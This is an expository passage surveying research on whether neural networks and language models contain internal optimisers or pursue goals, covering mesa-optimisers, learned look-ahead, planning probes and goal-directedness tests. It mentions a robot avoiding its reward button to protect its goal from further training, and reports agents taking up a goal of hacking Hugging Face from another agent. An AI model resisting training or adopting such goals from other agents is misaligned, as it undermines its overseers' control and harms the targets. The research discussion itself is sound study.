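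A satisficer with high standards will also look like an approximate maximiser, since she usually ends up with something close to the best option. Her choices alone would fit either account, so experimenters needed a record of the search to tell the two apart.

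## Evidence from inside trained neural networks

Trained neural networks are a good place to look for internal optimisers because researchers can read every number a network computes and change any of them to see what happens. In studies of human choice, researchers can at best record which options a person examines. Every trained network is a product of optimisation, but the network itself may either compare options by a score or only have learned good responses.

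### Learned optimisers

Training adjusts a network's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until its outputs score well. Hubinger and colleagues call the trained network a *mesa-optimiser* if it searches for outputs or plans that do well by an objective represented inside it. This inner objective is whatever happened to produce good results during training, not something a person wrote.

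Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door, in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or to look for red things, and nobody can tell which until it enters a maze with blue doors and other red objects. Even then, the test doesn't show whether the agent compares routes or just turns towards anything red. They add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

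### Whether training by reward makes a network seek reward

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training a network with reward doesn't necessarily make it try to get reward.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the training algorithm adjust the robot's weights so that it is more likely to do the same in similar situations. This strengthens whatever led the robot to the bin, such as recognising a crisp packet and reaching for it, but not an interest in the button, because no such interest played a part. If the robot later works out what the button does, it may leave the button alone to protect its goal, as Bostrom's argument predicts, because pressing it would gradually train the robot to press buttons.

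One reply is that training selects agents that collect a lot of reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward, such as reaching the bin. Evolution is again the counterexample, since it selected humans for genetic fitness but few people aim at it. An agent selected for X therefore does not necessarily optimise X. Some trained agents may still seek reward, and Turner expects many to care about it to a lesser degree.

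The argument mainly concerns methods that use reward to adjust a policy directly. It doesn't apply to value iteration, which keeps a table of how much reward can follow from each state and eventually finds the policy that collects the most. Turner had also not analysed language models that learn from text before they receive any reward. He does expect some trained agents to optimise intelligently for objectives such as clearing rubbish. To find out whether a network does this, one has to look inside it.

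### Strong chess without a search program

Most chess programs examine many possible sequences of moves before choosing one. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play without a program to search ahead in this way. They took positions from 10 million games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict these estimates.

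Their largest network had 270 million parameters. It solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33 per cent of the starting positions had appeared in its training data. On the chess website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs.

The complete system still compares options. At each turn, a short program gets the network's estimate for every legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate, so the system is an internal optimiser that looks one move deep. Several winning moves may all get the top score. Because the system has no plan to stick to, it can then switch between different ways of winning until the game ends in a draw. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose in such cases.

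They also trained networks to name the best move directly, much as the response table does. In a comparison of small networks, this version solved 65.7 per cent of the puzzles, against 83.3 per cent for the version that scores moves, though much of the gap seems to come from a difference in the amount of training data. For both versions, Stockfish had searched extensively beforehand, and its estimates for the largest training set took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one machine.

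### Looking for look-ahead

A network that plays without a search program might still search internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigates this in the network of another engine, Leela Chess Zero. The network has 109 million parameters and reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess without the engine's search program. It computes a separate set of *activations*, the intermediate numbers between input and output, for each of the 64 squares.

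From 900,000 puzzles, Jenner and colleagues kept the 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should use information about the rook's move when it chooses the knight's. *Activation patching* can test this:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability it gives to the right move.
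2. Run it on a slightly altered board that leads it to prefer another move, and save the activations.
3. Run it on the original puzzle again, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with the saved ones, and see how much the probability changes.

When the researchers did this in the tenth of 15 layers, on the square where the player's next piece would land (h4 in the example), the log odds of the right move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect of doing this on any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

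They also trained a *probe*, a small separate program that predicts something from a network's activations. Their probe predicted the player's next move with 92 per cent accuracy. When they trained it on a copy of the network with random weights, it was only 15 per cent accurate, so the probe wasn't computing the moves by itself.

Patching shows that the network uses the information the probe found in it. Together, the two results are good evidence of look-ahead, at least in difficult puzzles. But Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several, as an internal optimiser would. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. According to *The Algorithm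 Is Not the Behavior* (2025), learned preferences can override the look-ahead, so the network doesn't always play the move that looking ahead would favour.

### Reading and editing plans in Sokoban

More direct evidence comes from a network trained to play Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game from reward, with no planning program or model of the game built in. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions.

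The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Each probe received only the 32 activations for its own square, so it couldn't compute a route from the rest of the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Sometimes a path first followed an obvious but blocked route and then changed to a longer one. The decoded plans became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

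The researchers then edited the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. On the short route, they added the pattern of activations that the probe had learned to classify as "never". At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for that route's direction. In other runs, they added random patterns of similar size. The table gives the share of levels that the agent then solved by the long route, for edits to each of the network's three layers.

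| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own path, patterns from the probe | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Agent's own path, random patterns | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Path of a box, patterns from the probe | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Path of a box, random patterns | 32% | 31% | 4% |

This is strong evidence that the plans guide the agent's behaviour. The evidence that the agent evaluates them is weaker, because it consists mostly of examples in which a decoded plan improves.

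*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in a network of the same design. The network has 96 *channels*, each a grid of activations that matches the game's grid. A high value in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. The weights extend paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another path form. If two paths conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other.

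Clearing the memory of the 59 channels that store paths reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while clearing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent. The difference isn't just due to the number of channels, because clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced the share by 41.3 per cent.

A network can evidently learn something close to search without anyone programming it to. Whether this makes the network an internal optimiser depends on how strictly one reads the definition. It constructs alternative paths and keeps the stronger one, so the strength of an activation works somewhat like a score. But this strength applies to only part of a path, and may not be the explicit objective for whole plans that Hubinger and colleagues require.

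### Planning in language models

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say that a model plans if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to write that word and to choose earlier words that suit it. Predicting the later word with a probe isn't enough to show planning, because a probe could also predict the future outputs of a program that only counts in twos, and that program wouldn't be planning.

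In one of Hanna and Ameisen's tests, a model has to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an accountant", it must take the noun into account before it chooses between "a" and "an". The researchers tested five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and only the largest reliably wrote "an" where it was needed. The models became less likely to write "an" when they switched off the activations that represented the noun. In cases where a model had failed, multiplying these activations by five made "an" much more likely.

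Rhyming couplets can show whether a model plans more than a word or so ahead. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a line ending in "grab it", represented the word "rabbit" in advance and wrote a second line that led up to it. The Qwen models often identified a rhyme early but seldom planned the rest of the line around it.

Other experiments also give mixed results. In *What's the plan?* (2026), researchers edited a model's activations at the line break to favour a different rhyme, and the model produced that rhyme in 832 of 1,000 attempts. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested, including one with 70 billion parameters, contain information about the rhyme at the line break but don't use it, relying instead on the last word of the first line.

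Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size, so larger models may plan further ahead. But a model needs only a target to write towards a chosen word. It could select "rabbit" because that was the first rhyme to become active, without scoring any others.

### What competence at many goals implies

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, approach the question from the other direction and prove what any sufficiently competent agent must have learned. Their agent receives a goal, such as "reach the store and then the office", and acts in a finite world that it can observe completely. A *world model* is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Suppose that for every goal of up to *n* steps, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Then an observer who knows only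 its policy can work out the probability P of any such change with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with probability 0.5 and goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent does as well as possible, and at most about 0.14 if it succeeds only half as often. With goals of up to 5,001 steps, these limits fall to 0.01 and 0.014.

Like Richens and Everitt's proof about changed surroundings, this proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches, but it uses either-or goals. Suppose a button works 70 per cent of the time, and the agent must commit to making it work either at least *k* times in ten presses or fewer than *k* times. The chance of at least seven successes is 65 per cent, and the chance of at least eight is 38 per cent. A competent agent will therefore switch to "fewer" when *k* goes from seven to eight, which shows that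 the button works about seven times in ten. More presses give a more exact estimate.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if all its goals depend only on the next step. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that can't observe everything. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) considers it unrealistic to expect an agent's model to be accurate everywhere, and examines which parts of the model a given task requires.

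A world model describes what leads to what without ranking the results, so it is not an objective. The same map of an office floor would help both a machine that seeks the lit room and one that avoids it. In the theorem, the goals come from outside the agent. Similarly, *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) finds that language models trained to solve planning problems encode which actions are valid, but a valid action need not be a good one.

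Having a world model also doesn't mean that an agent performs a search. A table listing a good action for every goal in every situation would satisfy the theorem, and an observer could work out the button's reliability from its entries, but the table would never compare two actions. Richens and colleagues state that they prove that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

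### When researchers find no plan

Probes and edits can show that a particular network plans in particular situations. Showing that a network doesn't plan is much harder, because a probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect. Bush and colleagues guessed correctly that their agent would store its plans square by square. If it had spread each plan across the whole board in a complicated code, the same probes might have found nothing. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels in their network. Jenner and colleagues left out puzzles that the network failed to solve, because they would not have known which line of play to look for.

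We can be sure the light follower doesn't search because we know what every wire in it does, but nobody understands a large neural network that well.

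## Tests of goal-directedness in language models

Researchers can test what a large language model does without understanding how it works inside, much as psychologists test rats. They give the model a goal, change something and see whether its behaviour changes too. Most of these tests bear on whether the behaviour is goal-directed or whether it has a maximising description. Researchers can learn little from them about internal optimisers unless they also look inside the model.

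### How well a utility function predicts behaviour

Dennett proposed crediting a system with goals when this helps to predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this idea by comparing two predictions of a system's behaviour, one assuming that it pursues a certain utility function and the other assuming that it acts at random.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. A perfect maximiser would never miss, so the hypothesis has to allow for less competent mice. For every level of success that a mouse could have, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it. This is the "maximum entropy" step, and it avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does. The resulting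 predictions all have the form

P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β is higher the more reliably the mouse gets the cheese. With β at 0 the mouse goes either way equally often, and with β at 0.69 it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The score is

average log-probability of the actual choices, using the best β − the same average for random guessing

For this mouse, the first term is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50 and the second is ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β may be negative. The score reflects how unlikely the result is to be an accident, whether good or bad for the mouse.

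If a system's goal is unknown, researchers can try a whole class of utility functions and keep the one that best predicts its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small grid with a cliff along one edge. As they enlarged the area that counted as the goal, the best policy's score for that goal fell, because success became easier and was therefore weaker evidence that the policy was aiming for it. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high because the policy always headed for the nearest part of the goal area, as if it were pursuing a narrower goal.

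The goal-directedness score depends heavily on what the utility function may refer to. If the function may refer to the system's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, just as a twitching robot maximises a function that rewards twitching. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. But if the function leaves out something the system's goal depends on, the score may be misleadingly low.

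The measure is also defined in terms of a utility function, so it can't detect a purpose that no utility function fits. One example is the agent that prefers the accountant's higher salary to the lower one but has no preference between either accounting job and being a musician. Suppose it tosses a coin whenever it has no preference, and we observe one choice from each of the three pairs. The best utility function predicts that the agent will choose the higher salary over the lower one 82 per cent of the time, but it always does. It also predicts that the agent will choose the better-paid accounting job over music 68 per cent of the time, but it does so only half the time. The score over the three choices is 0.35. A description that included the lack of preference would predict the choices as well as possible and score 0.69. The measure therefore makes an agent with consistent but incomplete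 preferences look like a maximiser that makes mistakes.

### Changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues' criterion, that an agent would act differently if its actions had different effects, doesn't involve utility. To apply it, an experimenter has to change a rule of the environment, not just the present situation. For a mouse crossing ice to find cheese, putting the cheese on the left in one trial changes the situation. Putting the cheese on the left in most trials, or making the mouse slip the wrong way more often, changes a rule. The mouse must also be able to learn about the change, for example through repeated trials.

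This separates systems that may get the same score on the first measure. While the lamp stays in place, the response table and the route planner can take the same route. If someone swaps the wires to the wheels, so that an instruction to turn left turns the machine right, a route planner with information about the swap will change its instructions, but the response table won't. The light follower can follow a moved lamp, but it fails here too because the swapped wires steer it away from the light.

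The criterion requires someone to decide which parts of the situation count as rules, and it gives only a yes-or-no answer. When Kenton and colleagues then draw a diagram of the agent, they also label some variables as objectives that its decisions optimise, which reintroduces utility.

A language model's weights are usually fixed after training, like the instructions in the response table, but a user can tell the model in the prompt that the controls have changed. If the model then acts differently, it seems to pass the test without retraining.

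Neither measure can fully separate a system's goals from its beliefs because, without further assumptions, the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two, as Levine also notes.

### Whether models use the abilities they have

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability or may not be making full use of it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to distinguish these by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

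goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random actions) / (result with full use of its abilities − result of random actions)

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are typically off by about 10 per cent. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model to find the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of this size and always stacked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated builder's average 16.8 and the model's average 16.2. The model's goal-directedness is its gain over random towers divided by the simulated builder's gain, which is 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it uses its measurements as well as possible.

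Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They ran each model 30 times per task with three, four and five blocks. The tasks included dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and building these towers despite random errors and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest.

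The clearest shortfall was in gathering information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers. The longer text in the larger tasks did not explain the drop. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

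Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below its abilities.

These results are evidence that the models didn't maximise the result they had been asked for, but weaker evidence that they lacked the goal. The formula gives full marks only for the best achievable result, so a satisficer that stops measuring once a tower seems tall enough loses points. Everitt and colleagues also point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. Such a model might be trading a taller tower against a shorter answer, as animals trade food against effort. The test measures pursuit of the goal in the prompt and can't show what else a model may be pursuing.

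### Beliefs and plans in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with probes. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and varied from open floors to mazes.

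The model chose an optimal step every time on open grids but only 67 per cent of the time in mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as moving right.

Another experiment comes close to the test that Kenton and colleagues propose. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model picked it up in only 17 per cent of runs. Its behaviour therefore depended on whether the key was useful, but it did not adjust fully, as 75 per cent of its remaining mistakes were steps towards the useless key. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with a useless key about two thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from texts about games that keys mean progress,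 and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

They then trained probes to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its activations. The probes identified about 70 to 75 per cent of squares correctly and placed the goal, on average, less than two squares from its true position. On average, 58 per cent of the model's mistaken steps would have been sensible if the grid had matched the probe's reconstruction, so the model may have been pursuing the goal with an inaccurate picture of the grid.

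Some of this agreement is probably chance. On a fairly open grid, two of the four possible steps often lead towards the goal, so a step that is wrong for the true position has a good chance of being right for a slightly different one. Agreement was 88 per cent on the most open grids that produced mistakes and 37 per cent in mazes. Overall, an average of about 87 per cent of the model's steps fitted the true grid, and about 82 per cent fitted the reconstructed one.

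Probes for plans in GPT-OSS-20B gave modest results. Just before the model acted, a probe could predict its next step 66 per cent of the time. Before the model had written out any reasoning, a probe could predict its first five steps correctly 7 per cent of the time, against 0.1 per cent by guessing. Changing the activations affected the model's choices only when the researchers changed all layers at once, whereas edits to a single layer could redirect the agent in the Sokoban network. The evidence that GPT-OSS-20B acts on a stored plan is thus much weaker than the evidence for the Sokoban network, and it does not show the model scoring one route against another.

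### Whether stated preferences fit a utility function

In a grid world, the researcher chooses the goal. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, instead looked for preferences that nobody had put in the prompt. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed these in pairs to 23 models and told each to answer only "A" or "B". Because a model may favour whichever option comes first, they asked each question in both orders.

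They then fitted a utility function to the answers. A model doesn't always answer the same way, so each outcome gets a bell curve of utilities with its own average μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

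The preferences of larger models fitted a utility function better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes had circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A), compared with 25 per cent for random choices. The utility that larger models gave to a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

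Mazeika and colleagues provide good evidence that one kind of behaviour, answering forced choices, can be described as maximising, and that this description could have failed to fit. Their conclusion that models have value systems which guide their actions goes considerably further than this evidence.

One objection to forced-choice tests is that a model limited to answering "A" or "B" can't indicate that it has no preference, so the method can't distinguish the lack of a preference from a weak preference or a random answer. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued lives from some countries several times as highly as lives from others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared answers about the same countries with and without a neutral option. A ranking of countries appeared when the scale forced a choice. The paper presents this as an example of how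 a study's format can shape the preferences it finds.

Consistency may also depend on how one asks. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether models' average numerical judgements could come from one stable utility function measured in dollars, and finds that they could not. The paper concerns systems in which a model estimates what a person wants from that person's description. The inconsistencies might therefore lie in the model's estimates of other people's preferences rather than in any preferences of its own.

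### Whether a preferred outcome makes a model work harder

The most serious objection is that a model may rank outcomes consistently when asked but ignore that ranking when carrying out tasks. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Zhou and Ackerman first repeated the forced choices and found utility functions that predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out answers.

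Zhou and Ackerman next asked the models to write competition entries, which were essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. In the main test, each model did the same task twice. It was told once that a sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked highly if its text won, and once that a sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked low. Three other language models then picked the better text without knowing which was which. Zhou and Ackerman also changed the prompt in other ways to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference.

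| Version of the prompt | Compared with | Share of decided comparisons it won |
|---|---|---|
| Winning funds an outcome the model ranks highly | Winning funds an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to make an effort | Does not urge it | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Winning funds something harmful | Names no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. This experiment resembles outcome devaluation tests on rats. The value of success changed, at least according to the models' own rankings, but the quality of the work did not. Telling the models to try harder had a large effect, so they had not already been writing as well as they could.

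The models may not have believed in the sponsor, or saving any lives at all may have been reason enough to write well. But they wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they didn't simply ignore the promised outcome. Developers had probably trained them to avoid harmful outcomes of that kind. Overall, an instruction or a trained aversion predicted the models' effort much better than their own utility function did.

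### Systematic and random errors

An agent that steadily maximises the wrong thing should make the same kind of mistake again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested for this by asking models each question at least 30 times and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. A model's mean squared error is its bias squared plus its variance. Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that answers 3 and 5 has a bias of 4 and a variance of 1, so variance makes up about 6 per cent of its error. A model that answers −4 and 6 has a bias of 1 and a variance of 25, so variance makes up about 96 per cent. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error *error-incoherence*. For multiple-choice questions, they used a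 version of this split that works with probabilities.

"The Hot Mess of AI" tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repair, and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that was random. The difficulty of the questions does not seem to fully explain this, because the pattern also appeared between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were right about equally often.

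Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all groups of questions. Their remaining errors were more systematic on easy questions and, less clearly, more random on the hardest ones. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the random share of errors, as expected, but an agent can't average over several attempts once it has sent an email or deleted a file.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias shrank faster than variance as network size increased. The networks seemed to learn which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably. Hägele and colleagues argue more generally that very few of the ways a complex system can develop over time amount to optimising a fixed function, so a model will act as an optimiser only if developers put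 considerable effort into making it one.

The results are evidence against the idea that these models fail mainly because they consistently pursue a wrong goal, but they don't show that the models have no goals. Someone who badly wants the right answer but has to guess will also give scattered answers, and a quantilizer scatters its choices by design. A systematic error can come from a false belief as easily as from a wrong goal. The tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They expect systematic errors to dominate in capable models whose training rewarded the wrong thing.

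### Goals that come from the context

The studies found little sign that these models maximise a fixed objective of their own, which should have shown up in different settings. A sentence of encouragement changed how hard the models worked, but the promise of an outcome they had ranked highly did not. They seem instead to follow goals supplied by the context, though imperfectly, and old associations, such as the one with keys, can interfere.

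Levine reports an incident outside the laboratory in July 2026, in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, after another AI agent gave them that goal. The incident shows that agents can adopt a goal that no human gave them and act on it together, but it doesn't show whether they were maximising anything or would have kept the goal in another setting.

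A goal given in the context can still be an objective. If a prompt tells a model to make a number as high as possible, and the model compares its options by that number, it is an internal optimiser while it does so. The tests with blocks suggest that the models of early 2025 did this only partly, though newer ones may do it more thoroughly. Levine reports that by May 2026, AI systems could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person around sixteen hours, which would be hard for a system that kept losing track of its goal. Everitt and colleagues had also tried models that reason at length before they act, but left them out because they kept making up the environment's replies.
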